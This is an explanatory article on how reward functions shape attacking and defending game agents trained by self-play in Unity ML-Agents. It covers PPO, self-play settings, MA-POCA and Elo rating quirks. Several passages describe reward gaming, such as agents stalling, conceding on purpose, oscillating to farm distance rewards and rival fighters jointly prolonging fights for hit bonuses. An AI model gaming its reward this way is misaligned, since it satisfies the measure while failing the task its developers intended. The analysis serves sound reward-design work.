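# How reward functions shape attacking and defending game agents trained in Unity ML-Agents

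## What does it mean to train game agents against each other?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward. Game developers use this method to produce characters that play against people or other programs. When two characters have opposed aims, such as scoring and preventing a score, both can learn at once by playing against each other. Unity ML-Agents, an open-source toolkit for the Unity game engine, supports this kind of training. The developer decides what counts as good play by writing a reward function, the rule that gives each character a number at each step of the game.

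### One learner

A simple example is a small football pitch with a striker, a goalkeeper and a ball. For now, the goalkeeper follows a fixed script and only the striker learns. The striker is an agent, meaning a game character whose actions come from a learned policy. Several times a second it receives an observation, such as a list of numbers giving the direction and distance of the ball, the goal and the goalkeeper. The observation usually leaves out part of the game's state. The policy, here a neural network, uses the observation to assign a probability to each available action (run forward, turn, kick), and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. An episode is one run of play, which lasts until someone scores or time runs out, and then the pitch resets.

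Suppose the striker gets +1 for a goal and 0 at every other step. Training tries to maximise the discounted return, the sum of all rewards in the episode with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a goal at step 50 is worth about 0.61 and a goal at step 200 about 0.13. So the striker already gets a higher return by scoring early, even though every goal earns the same +1. Because kicks and bounces vary, training aims to maximize the average return over many episodes.

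Unity ships a similar game, Strikers Vs. Goalie, in which two strikers play against one goalkeeper. An older version of Unity's documentation lists a reward of +1 for a striker when the ball enters the goal and an "existential penalty" of 0.001, which is subtracted at each step. With these rewards, the early goal gives a return of about 0.57, the late goal about 0.05, and 200 steps without a goal about −0.09.

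### How the policy improves

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of the algorithms in ML-Agents that use such returns to improve a policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). By 2024 it was among the most popular methods of its type, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

The current policy first plays for a while, and the trainer records what happened. A second learned function, the value function $V$, predicts the return from each situation. Say the striker has the ball at the edge of the penalty area and $V$ predicts 0.30. The striker shoots low to the left, the ball goes in, and the return from that point turns out to be 0.57. The shot did 0.27 better than expected. That difference is the advantage of the action, and PPO makes actions with a positive advantage more probable in similar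 situations and actions with a negative advantage less probable. In practice the trainer doesn't have to wait for the end of the episode. It can compare successive predictions,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, and add up these surprises with weights that shrink over time.

One lucky goal is poor evidence, and PPO goes over the same batch of play several times, so it could easily overreact. Its remedy is to limit how much an update can gain from any one action. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the recorded action divided by its old probability, and $A_t$ its estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

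$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if the old policy chose the low left shot 10% of the time, the update gains nothing by pushing that above 12%. After a bad result it gains nothing by pushing below 8%. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: a change in the wrong direction still counts against the update in full. Big changes of behaviour remain possible, but they take many rounds of fresh play.

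Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, none of which involved an opponent, with three runs of each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. With no clip and no other restraint, it averaged −0.39, worse than a random policy, mostly because its score collapsed on one task.

### Two learners

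When the goalkeeper learns too, the standard model is the Markov game. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives its general form. A two-player Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions, a reward function for each player, a discount factor and a distribution of starting states. At each step, both players act, the game moves to its next state, and each player receives its own reward. If the players receive only partial observations, as they do in most Unity soccer environments, the game is partially observable.

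The game is zero-sum if the two rewards always cancel, as when a goal gives the striker +1 and the goalkeeper −1. Otherwise it is general-sum. Even a penalty of 0.001 per step for the striker makes the game general-sum if the goalkeeper gets no matching reward. Cohen (2020), in *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents*, introduced self-play as a tool for zero-sum games, yet the reward he reported for Unity's two-against-two Soccer game was +1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and −0.0003 per step for all four players. Both teams lose reward through delay, so they share a small interest in finishing quickly, but the penalty is so small that the game is still very nearly zero-sum.

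With one learner, "the best policy" has a plain meaning. With two, the best way to shoot depends on how the goalkeeper dives. Game theorists therefore start from the best response, the strategy that earns a player the most against a given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player can gain by changing alone. In symbols, $(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*)$ is an equilibrium if

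$$u_1(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ge u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2^*) \quad \text{and} \quad u_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2^*) \ge u_2(\pi_1^*, \pi_2)$$

for every alternative $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected return.

A penalty kick is a simple example. The striker shoots left or right while the goalkeeper dives left or right (both from the striker's point of view), and the ball goes in exactly when the two directions differ. A striker who always shoots left loses to a goalkeeper who always dives left, who loses to a striker who switches to the right, and so on. In the only equilibrium, both players choose left or right at random with equal probability, and half of all kicks go in. Zhang and colleagues describe computing an equilibrium as generally intractable in complex games, so the concept is more useful to developers as a standard for comparison than as a solution they can look up.

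Nor does PPO search for an equilibrium directly. Each agent just improves its own return, treating the other as part of the scenery, and the scenery keeps changing. From the striker's side, the chance of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$ is

$$P_{\text{striker}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{keeper}}(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

where $b$ runs over the goalkeeper's possible actions (for simplicity, the goalkeeper here observes the whole state). The physics, $P$, stays the same throughout. The goalkeeper's policy doesn't, so the left-hand side changes every time the goalkeeper learns something. Suppose an untrained goalkeeper dives left on only 20% of penalties. Left-hand shots score 80% of the time and the striker comes to favour them. Then the goalkeeper learns to dive left on 90%, and the same kick scores 10% of the time. The value function still predicts a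 likely goal, every left-hand shot now looks like a bad surprise, and the striker drifts to the right until the goalkeeper follows.

This is called non-stationarity, and it is a problem because, as Cohen points out, standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the transition rules stay fixed. Cohen also notes that an agent trained against one style of play may learn to beat only that style. Varied opponents help with this, but they make the learner's environment even less stable. The opponent's strength also matters, because a beginner who faces an expert almost never scores and so gets almost no reward to learn from.

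Game agents are usually trained against each other through self-play, in which an agent's opponents are current or past versions of the policies in training. The opponents therefore improve roughly as fast as the agent does. ML-Agents saves frozen copies of earlier policies, called snapshots, and trains the agent against one for a while before switching to another.

In Cohen's account, Arthur Samuel used self-play in the 1950s for a checkers program, which he published in 1959. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon (1995) learned backgammon the same way and came close to the level of human experts. Tesauro valued the method because it kept human prejudices about good play out of the program. Self-play later produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. In 2019 it reached video games where both sides act at once and see only part of the field, with OpenAI Five in Dota 2 and DeepMind's AlphaStar in StarCraft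 II. Unity added self-play to ML-Agents in version 0.14, in February 2020.

### Unity ML-Agents

Unity is a commercial engine for building games and simulations, with its own physics and graphics. Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018) argued in *Unity*, the paper that introduced the ML-Agents toolkit, that game engines are good for reinforcement learning research because researchers can build almost any task in them and control nearly every detail. A later revision of the paper describes version 1.0 of the toolkit.

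One half of ML-Agents is the Unity scene, which contains the pitch, the ball, the players and the C# scripts that run them. A developer marks a player as an agent and attaches sensors to it, such as rays that detect objects and measure how far away they are. A component called the Academy counts the steps and coordinates the agents. Each agent's policy has a behaviour name, and agents with the same name share one policy and pool their experience. Strikers Vs. Goalie uses two names, Striker and Goalie, so it trains two separate policies.

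The other half is the trainer, a Python program that runs the learning algorithms. Unity's *ML-Agents Overview* states that the C# package doesn't contain them. During training, the game can run at up to a hundred times normal speed. As it runs, it sends observations and rewards to the trainer, which sends back actions. Afterward, the developer can put the trained network into the game, where it runs without the trainer.

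The reward function is written in C# script on the Unity side, and the trainer receives only the numbers it produces. A developer can therefore double the reward for a goal or delete a time penalty by editing a line of code, without changing the physics, the sensors or the learning algorithm.

Unity still maintains the toolkit. Its *Changelog* dates version 4.0.0 to 28 August 2025 and version 4.0.3 to 17 April 2026, and Unity's package registry lists version 4.1.0, dated 29 July 2026. The main change in 4.1.0 is a move from Gym, a widely used Python interface for learning environments, to its successor, Gymnasium. The release notes from 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 are mostly compatibility work and bug fixes, and they list no changes to PPO or self-play.

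### Changing only the reward

When an agent's play changes, the reward is only one possible cause. In the releases shortly before version 0.14, Unity included no trained policy for its Soccer game because it could not train one reliably. Cohen credits the later success to self-play and a redesign that removed the fixed striker and goalkeeper positions. Because several things changed at once, a developer can't use this result to work out what any single reward term did. That would require changing only that term and keeping everything else the same.

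Even then, the effect can appear in the other agent's behavior. In the penalty kick example, a developer who wants more goals in the left corner might raise the striker's reward for a goal there from 1 to 2. A goal on the right still earns the striker 1, and the goalkeeper still loses 1 for any goal. At the new equilibrium, the striker still shoots left half the time, because the goalkeeper could exploit any lean to the left by always diving that way. The goalkeeper now dives left on two kicks in three, which makes the two corners equally good for the striker, with an expected reward of $2 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$ on the left and $1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}$ on the right. Goals in the left corner therefore fall from one kick in four to one in six, even though the developer raised the reward for them.

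Real agents may never reach an equilibrium, and players in a real match have far more than two choices, so this kind of arithmetic can't be used to predict what happens on a Unity pitch. That takes experiments that keep the game fixed, change the reward, and observe what else changes.

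## How does ML-Agents train an attacker against a defender?

ML-Agents trains only one side at a time, while the other side plays with frozen policies. After a set number of steps, it freezes the side that was learning and trains the other. Cohen explained that facing a frozen opponent for a while makes the game more stable for the learner.

### A training run

Besides its behaviour name, each player in Strikers Vs. Goalie has a team ID, a whole number from 0 upward that determines the player's side. The two strikers might have team ID 0 and the goalkeeper team ID 1. An asymmetric game needs different behaviour names as well as different team IDs, according to *Agents*, a page of Unity's manual for the toolkit. The developer turns on self-play by adding self-play settings for each behaviour name to the training configuration file.

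The run then follows a loop in Unity's source code. The numbers below come from Unity's settings for this game. A step is one decision by one player, so the two strikers add two steps for each one the goalkeeper adds.

1. The first team to register with the trainer becomes the learning team. Suppose it is the strikers. The goalkeeper starts as a frozen, untrained network.
2. Both sides play. The trainer passes the strikers' experience to PPO, which updates the Striker network. It discards the goalkeeper's experience and only counts the goalkeeper's steps, which Unity calls ghost steps.
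3. After every 50,000 striker steps, the trainer saves a snapshot of the Striker network. The pool holds ten snapshots, and once it is full each new one replaces the oldest.
4. After every 1,000 ghost steps, the trainer picks a goalkeeper again. With probability 0.5 it takes the latest Goalie policy. Otherwise it draws a snapshot from the Goalie pool, each with equal probability.
5. After 200,000 striker steps, the goalkeeper becomes the learning team and the strikers freeze. The trainer draws a new opponent and the loop continues with the roles reversed.

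During the strikers' first turn, the Goalie pool contains only the untrained network, so swapping goalkeepers has no effect. The strikers spend 200,000 steps learning to score against a goalkeeper that moves more or less at random. If the developer makes a turn longer than the whole run, the toolkit logs a warning, because the first team would never face a trained opponent.

Unity defines a symmetric game as one in which the opposing agents are "equal in form, function and objective", and gives Tennis and Soccer as examples. All players in such a game share one behaviour name, and therefore one network and one pool of snapshots. When the learning team changes from 0 to 1, the same network continues learning from the other team's side. In Strikers Vs. Goalie, by contrast, each network stays fixed while the other learns.

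The trainer saves snapshots of a policy only while that policy is learning, so the Goalie pool can't grow during the strikers' turn. For 200,000 steps the strikers face at most eleven different goalkeepers (ten snapshots and the latest policy), none of which improves. In a symmetric game, by contrast, the trainer adds new snapshots to the pool during a turn, and the "latest" opponent is a copy of the learner taken at the most recent swap.

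Performance can drop when training switches from one team to the other. In *MeanReward for Self-Play POCA Learner*, a thread on Unity's forum, the developer of a two-against-two card game reported that the agents' rating rose until the teams switched at 200,000 steps, then fell rapidly, with negative rewards. Separate networks for each team would explain this, because an untrained team would start learning against trained opponents. If the teams shared one network, the switch should barely affect the rating. The developer didn't say which setup the game used, so this explanation is a guess.

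### The five settings

Five settings control this loop. The defaults and typical ranges below come from Unity's *Training Configuration File*, except for one default that differs in the code.

| Setting | What it controls | Default | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| `save_steps` | Learner's steps between snapshots | 20,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| `team_change` | Learner's steps before the other team's turn | 5 × `save_steps` (100,000) | 4 to 10 × `save_steps` |
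| `swap_steps` | Ghost steps between changes of opponent | 2,000 in the code, 10,000 in the manual | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| `window` | Number of snapshots in the pool | 10 | 5 to 30 |
| `play_against_latest_model_ratio` | Probability that the next opponent is the latest policy | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |

Unity describes a single tradeoff behind all five, between stable learning and a policy that plays well against many kinds of opponent.

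`save_steps` and `window` together determine how far back the pool of snapshots reaches. With a low `save_steps`, the snapshots are near-copies of each other. Raising it gives the learner opponents with a wider range of skill, which makes its task harder and may require a longer run. A larger window has a similar effect because it keeps older policies in the pool. With the default settings, the pool covers the last 200,000 steps of a policy's training. In Unity's settings for Strikers Vs. Goalie, it covers 500,000 steps, or 1% of the 50 million-step maximum. Late in training, the strikers therefore never meet anything like the early goalkeepers, and they could lose the ability to beat them without anyone noticing.

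`team_change` sets the length of a turn. A long turn lets the learner improve against the current set of opponents, but too long a turn makes it overfit to them, and it may then fail against the next set. A short turn gives the other side few new snapshots to practise against, and one shorter than `save_steps` may give it none. Each behaviour name has its own value, so a developer can give longer turns to the side with the harder job.

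With a higher `play_against_latest_model_ratio`, the learner faces the newest opponent more often. That opponent is usually stronger, which may produce a better final policy, but it also changes more from one swap to the next. At 0, the learner faces only stored snapshots.

`swap_steps` is awkward because it counts the frozen team's steps, and the teams may differ in size. Unity gives this formula for a frozen team of $n$ agents against a learning team of $m$ agents, where $x$ is the number of swaps that the developer wants in a turn:

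$$\text{swap\_steps} = \frac{n}{m} \times \frac{\text{team\_change}}{x}$$

Suppose the developer wants four swaps in a turn of 200,000 steps. The formula gives ½ × 50,000 = 25,000 steps between swaps for the goalkeeper and 2 × 50,000 = 100,000 for the pair of strikers. Both values produce four swaps. While the strikers collect 200,000 steps between them, the goalkeeper takes 100,000, or four intervals of 25,000. While the goalkeeper collects 200,000, the strikers take 400,000, or four intervals of 100,000.

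Unity once used these values in its settings for the game. A later code change, *Self play hyperparameter improvements*, cut them to 1,000 and 4,000. It also lowered the general default from 10,000 to 2,000, which is below the manual's typical range. The ratio between the two teams' values stayed the same, but a turn now contains about 100 swaps instead of four.

The shorter spells probably help because they mix more opponents into each PPO update. In this game PPO updates the network after every 20,480 steps of experience. Under the old values, a learner played 50,000 of its own steps against each opponent, enough for two updates based on that opponent alone. Under the new values it plays 2,000, so each update draws on games against about ten opponents, some of them repeats. Unity warns that in long spells the learner can overfit to one opponent and then lose more often than expected to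 the next. Unity didn't include a comparison of results with its code change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Sharing a reward among teammates

If one of the two strikers passes and the other scores, both should learn something from the goal, but a shared +1 reward doesn't show what each contributed. In March 2021, Unity added a trainer for such cases, MA-POCA (multi-agent posthumous credit assignment).

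To use it, the developer registers the teammates as a group in the C# script and calls `AddGroupReward` when the team scores. Groups are separate from teams. If ten copies of the pitch ran in parallel, Strikers Vs. Goalie would still have two team IDs, but each pair of strikers would be its own group. The members of a group must have the same behaviour name, so a developer can't put a striker and a goalkeeper in one group if they have separate networks. Agents in a group can also receive individual rewards, but only while they are active.

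*On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. It uses a shared critic, a value function that takes in the observations of every active group member and predicts the return of the whole group. The critic is used only during training, and in the finished game each striker acts on its own observations.

A second network estimates how well the group would do without knowing what one particular agent chose. For agent $j$, it receives $j$'s observation $o_j$ and the observations and actions of the teammates, but not $j$'s own action. The advantage of that action is

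$$A_j = y - Q\big(o_j,\ \{(o_i, a_i)\}_{i \neq j}\big),$$

where $y$ is an estimate of the return that the group went on to earn. Suppose a striker near the goal passes half the time and shoots half the time. Given what its teammate is doing, a pass leads to an average group return of 0.8 and a shot to 0.2. The second network should then predict 0.5. A typical pass gets an advantage of +0.3 and a typical shot gets −0.3, even though the group reward is the same for both strikers. This prediction is known as a counterfactual baseline, and the idea comes from an earlier algorithm called COMA.

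"Posthumous" in the name refers to agents that leave the game early. An ordinary trainer gives no credit to a player that sacrifices itself for the team, because the player is gone by the time the team scores. The usual remedy is to keep the removed agent in a dummy state, called an absorbing state, until the others finish, but the critic then has to process placeholders for inactive agents.

Cohen and colleagues tested how much placeholders hinder learning on a simple task, averaging up to ten numbers. Placeholders filled the gaps when there were fewer than ten. An ordinary network took longer to learn as the maximum number of placeholders increased. An attention network, which needs no placeholders because it accepts a list of any length, learned much faster.

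MA-POCA therefore applies attention to the active agents only. The return estimate $y$ is a weighted average of terms that look $n$ steps ahead,

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(\text{agents active at step } t+n),$$

where $r$ is the group reward and $V$ is the shared critic. The agents active at step $t+n$ need not be the same as those active at step $t$. A removed player's last action can therefore get credit from rewards and predictions that arise after it has gone.

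The clearest test was Dungeon Escape, one of three Unity environments in the study. Five agents must leave a room through a locked door, and a dragon carries the key. An agent can kill the dragon only by running into it, which removes both from the game. A teammate can then pick up the key and open the door, which earns the group +1. PPO agents learned to use the key when they saw it, but they never learned to sacrifice themselves. They escaped about half the time because some agents ran into the dragon by accident, and their reward fell during training as they seemingly learned to avoid it.

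MA-POCA did much better than PPO in Dungeon Escape. It also learned much faster than COMA with absorbing states, although COMA eventually found the best policy too. Cohen and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on each of four tasks. On the two tasks where no agent appeared or disappeared, MA-POCA learned only slightly faster than COMA.

None of the four tasks had an opponent that learned, so the results are evidence about teamwork, not about attack against defence. The shared critic also receives only its own group's observations, so it does not solve the problem of a changing opponent. Developers can still combine MA-POCA with self-play, as Unity does in a settings file for its two-against-two soccer game.

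### The Elo rating

With a single learner, a rising reward usually means progress. Against a learning opponent it may not, because a striker can improve steadily and still score no more often if the goalkeeper improves as fast. For this reason Unity's *ELO Rating System* recommends tracking an Elo rating, a number that estimates relative strength from wins and losses. Hugging Face's *Self-Play*, a lesson in the AI company's course on reinforcement learning, sets out the two formulas. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

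$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

and after the game A's new rating is

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A).$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ limits how far one game can move the rating. Suppose A is rated 2600, B is rated 2300 and $K$ is 16. A's expected score is 0.849. A win raises A's rating by about 2 points to 2602, and a loss lowers it by about 14 to 2586. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

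Unity's manual also uses $K = 16$. In its example, two tennis agents start at 1200, and after one game the winner has 1208 and the loser 1192. But in Unity's code the change is $S_A - E_A$ with no multiplier, so $K$ is effectively 1 and the same game leaves the winner at 1200.5 and the loser at 1199.5. A developer who expects the manual's larger changes could easily mistake a normal rating curve for a stalled one.

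The rating changes even more slowly in symmetric games. When the learner plays the latest version of itself, the code uses one stored rating for both players, so a win adds half a point and subtracts half a point, leaving the rating unchanged. By default, about half of the opponents are the latest version, so only about half of the games can change the rating.

The Elo rating does not affect training in ML-Agents. The trainer saves snapshots on a fixed schedule and draws opponents at random, regardless of how well they are doing. *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) instead added a policy to the pool of opponents once the policy's Elo rating exceeded that of the best agent so far by 10 points. An error in the rating would then change which opponents the agents learn from, whereas in ML-Agents it would mislead only the developer.

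### How the last reward decides the result

Such errors are easy to make because the toolkit has no separate record of who won. When an episode ends, the code adds together each learning agent's individual and group rewards from its last step. A positive total counts as a win, a negative total as a loss, and zero as a draw. Unity tells developers to make the final reward +1, −1 or 0, but the code checks only the sign.

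A small shaping reward on the last step can make ML-Agents record a draw as a win or a loss. The Soccer reward that Cohen reported includes a penalty of 0.0003 per step for every player. If time runs out with no goal and the game's script ends the episode as a completed game, the final reward is −0.0003, so the code records a loss for whichever team is learning. Between equal players, the rating drops by half a point when it should not change. A bonus of 0.01 for standing near the ball would instead turn the same draw into a win.

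Larger shaping rewards can reverse the recorded result of a decisive game. If a goalkeeper gets +1.5 for touching the ball and −1 for conceding, and a shot goes in off its hands, the two rewards may fall on the same step and add up to +0.5, which the code records as a win for the goalkeeper. The touch and the goal don't have to happen at the same instant, because the toolkit sums all the rewards that a script adds between one decision and the next. The related command `SetReward` erases any reward the agent has earned since its last decision. If a script awards +1 for a goal and then sets a time penalty with `SetReward` before the episode closes, the +1 is lost from both the rating and the training data.

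Time limits cause a more serious problem for defenders. When time runs out, a script can end the episode as completed or mark it as interrupted, and Unity recommends the second for games that reach the maximum number of steps. The code doesn't rate interrupted episodes. If the defender's only task is to hold out until the end, the only games rated are those in which the attacker scored, so the attacker's rating can only rise and the defender's can only fall. To avoid this, the developer can end the episode as completed when time runs out and give the defender +1 and the attacker −1.

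A safer approach is to calculate ratings without using the reward. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) did this for agents that learned to play tag. Each saved version of the policy played 4,096 games against earlier versions, and the study computed the ratings only from wins, draws and losses, so shaping rewards could not affect the ratings. Ratings computed this way still compare a policy only with others in the same pool.

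### Starting with wins and losses

Unity advises developers to start self-play with the simplest reward, +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and to train for longer because this reward is rare. It also advises more caution about shaping rewards than with a single learner, because learning against an adversary is already unstable and non-stationary. For example, the value of a bonus for shots changes whenever the goalkeeper changes how it defends, which adds another source of change during training.

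The advice comes from Unity's experience, not from a published comparison of rewards. Cohen did report that earlier versions of the toolkit needed "significant reward engineering" to train agents reliably in Tennis and Soccer, and that self-play reduced this need.

The forum post *Understanding Self-Play* (James_Initus, 2020) describes the kind of problem Unity has in mind. James_Initus was training two armed characters to shoot each other. He rewarded them for facing the right way when they fired and penalised them for firing without a target in view. The characters found each other by accident, pointed their weapons and never fired. They may have held fire because it was the only sure way to avoid the penalty, but he didn't test this. He then removed the extra rewards and rewarded only hits.

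## What can a reward contain, and what does each term do to the best strategy?

An agent rewarded only for wins and losses must discover for itself the intermediate behavior that leads to a win. A developer who finds this too slow may add a small penalty for each step, a bonus for each hit, or a bonus for moving toward the ball. Any of these can change the best strategy, meaning the one that earns the most reward against a given opponent. The developer can often work out the change on paper before training, though PPO may not find the best strategy.

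### Winning, losing and drawing

Multiplying a whole reward function by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are best, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out. But larger rewards can make learning unstable, so Unity advises developers to keep the reward between two decisions within −1 and 1.

The size of the penalty for a loss relative to the reward for a win can change the best strategy, but only in some games. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and $-w$ for a loss. Before discounting, a strategy that wins with probability $p$ and loses with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $p - wq$. Suppose also that an open attack wins 50% of games and loses 40%, while a cautious one wins 20% and loses 15%. With $w = 1$, the expected reward is 0.10 for the open attack and 0.05 for the cautious one. With $w = 2$, these become −0.30 and −0.10, so the cautious attack is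 better.

If the game has no draws, then $q = 1 - p$ and the strategy earns $(1 + w)p - w$, which is highest when $p$ is highest, for any $w$. A larger penalty for losing therefore makes a striker cautious only if the game can end in a draw. If the defender wins when time runs out, the larger penalty has almost no effect on the best strategy, though discounting complicates this slightly. If draws are possible and each side loses 2 for a defeat but gains only 1 for a win, the two sides' rewards in every decisive game sum to −1, so both can do better by drawing.

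Discounting favours early goals, and it also reduces the penalty for a distant defeat. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 1 for losing 500 steps from now counts as only 0.007, and with 0.995, the top of Unity's typical range, it counts as 0.08. A defender that is sure to lose should therefore stall, even with no reward for lasting longer.

### Time penalties and survival bonuses

With a penalty of $c$ per step and a discount factor $\gamma$, playing on for ever costs

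$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

| Penalty per step | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.995$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |

At the toolkit's default discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.001 per step adds up to 0.1 over endless play, a tenth of the penalty for a defeat. At 0.999 it adds up to 1.0, so conceding at once, for −1, is as good as playing on forever. That discount factor is outside Unity's typical range, but a developer might well choose it for a long game so that distant wins still count.

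In its general advice on rewards, Unity suggests a penalty of 0.05 per step for tasks that an agent should finish quickly. If that penalty were used in a match with the default discount factor, a player that couldn't score within about 40 steps would get a higher return by conceding on purpose.

Let $C = c/(1-\gamma)$, and suppose the game ends at step $n$ with a final reward $R$. The player's return is

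$$-c(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) + \gamma^n R = -C + \gamma^n (R + C).$$

The $-C$ at the front is the same however the game goes, so the penalty has the same effect as adding $C$ to the final reward of every finished game. With $C = 0.1$, a win counts as 1.1, a draw as 0.1 and a loss as −0.9. A losing player still gains by stalling, because discounting shrinks the −0.9 as the game goes on. Once $C$ exceeds 1, even a loss has a positive value, so a losing player does best to lose as soon as possible. $C$ reaches 1 when the penalty per step, $c$, equals $1 - \gamma$, which is 0.01 at the default setting.

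Without discounting, the total penalty for playing on has no limit. At 0.001 per step, a thousand steps are penalized as much as a defeat, and a player who is certain to lose should always lose at once, since every further step adds to the penalty. ML-Agents prevents this by requiring a discount factor below 1, but a developer who simply adds up an episode's rewards ignores the discount. Over 5,000 steps, the raw penalties total −5, while their discounted value at the first step is −0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99.

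A survival bonus for a defender follows the same formula with the sign reversed, so it subtracts from every final reward. In Unity's ball-balancing example, the agent gets 0.1 for each step it keeps the ball up, which is worth 10 over endless play at a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose a developer gave a defender that bonus, plus a final reward of 1 for winning the ball or −1 for losing. Compared with playing forever, winning immediately would be worth −9 and losing immediately −11, so the defender's best strategy would be to leave the ball alone and keep the game going. A quick win is better than endless play only if the bonus is below 0.01 per step.

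### Hits, touches and captures

An agent receives an event reward for something that usually comes before a win, such as touching the ball. But a win happens once per episode, while the agent can touch the ball many times. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot soccer player whose rewards for getting the ball outweigh its reward for scoring. At a discount factor of 0.99, even a bonus of 0.1 for a touch every ten steps is worth 1.05 over endless play, slightly more than scoring immediately and ending the episode.

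A bonus for saves has a similar effect on a goalkeeper. The goalkeeper can earn the bonus again only if the attacker shoots again, so it gives up chances to earn more reward when it clears the ball upfield. A bonus for a capture that ends the round doesn't cause this problem, because the agent can earn it only once per round.

Event rewards can also give the two sides a common interest. Suppose two fighters get +1 for winning and −1 for losing, and each hit gives the attacker 0.1 but takes nothing from the victim. Every hit then adds 0.1 to the pair's combined reward. If each lands ten hits and the fight ends in a draw, each collects 1.0 before discounting, the same as the reward for winning. With outcome rewards alone, their combined reward could never exceed 0. The fighters can arrive at a long, even exchange without communicating if each learns separately that ending the fight stops its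 hit rewards.

If the victim loses 0.1 for each hit, the same exchange gives both fighters a net reward of zero, and the game is zero-sum again. More generally, a developer can give each side its own bonuses minus the opponent's.

Losing the zero-sum property affects what training can converge to. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) explains that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives a player the same expected payoff. In a general-sum game, payoffs can differ between equilibria. With one-sided hit bonuses, a quick fight and an endless one might both be equilibria, and the developer can't be sure of getting the one they wanted.

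*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes fighting games that start from a zero-sum reward of +1 and −1. Standard algorithms learned poorly from it, so the researchers added a dense reward, which is given during the fight. They chose it so that the stronger policy always has the higher expected reward. This condition is weaker than the zero-sum property. If one fighter lands eleven hits and the other lands ten, for example, the condition can hold while both receive as much reward as they would for a win. The weights in the dense reward also let users set how aggressive the agent is, so the reward favours some styles of play over others.

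When the two sides' rewards don't sum to zero, the thing to check is whether both sides can gain together. A nonzero sum is not always a problem. If a developer doubles all of the attacker's rewards, the totals no longer sum to zero, but neither side's best strategy changes.

### Costs for actions

A penalty on an action makes it worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds the penalty. If a shot carries a penalty of 0.05 and a goal earns 1, the agent should shoot only when doing so raises the chance of a goal by more than five percentage points (ignoring discounting and rebounds). The same applies to a penalty on a goalkeeper's dives.

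Sometimes the developer wants a penalty to make an agent hold back. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents* (2025) trained an attacker and a defender in a simulated computer network and penalized the defender whenever it restricted harmless traffic. The penalty created a tradeoff between security and availability, whereas without it the defender could restrict everybody.

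A penalty can discourage an action before the agent has learned to use it well. An untrained shooter hits so rarely that any penalty for firing may exceed the expected gain, so with its current aim it does best by not firing. It then gets no practice at aiming. This may have happened to the armed characters in James_Initus's project.

A penalty can also be too small to affect what an agent learns. In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026), an attacker learned when to jam the signals of a control system, with a penalty for each jam and a bonus for succeeding. Setting the bonus to 1,000, to match the defender's penalty, made it at least a hundred times larger than the difference in jamming penalties between jamming constantly and jamming half the time. The algorithm then failed to learn whether each jam was worth its penalty, so the researchers set the bonus to 100. The algorithm was not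 PPO, but the problem is likely to be general, since a value function that must predict numbers in the hundreds will tend to have errors larger than a small penalty.

### Distance and facing

A reward for moving toward the ball gives a striker feedback long before its first goal. Suppose the script pays 0.1 for a step toward the ball and charges nothing for a step away. The striker can step forward, step back and repeat. At a discount factor of 0.99, this loop is worth

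$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.0,$$

or five immediate goals. The standard example is a simulated bicycle from a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that it learned to ride in circles, collecting reward for progress instead of reaching its goal.

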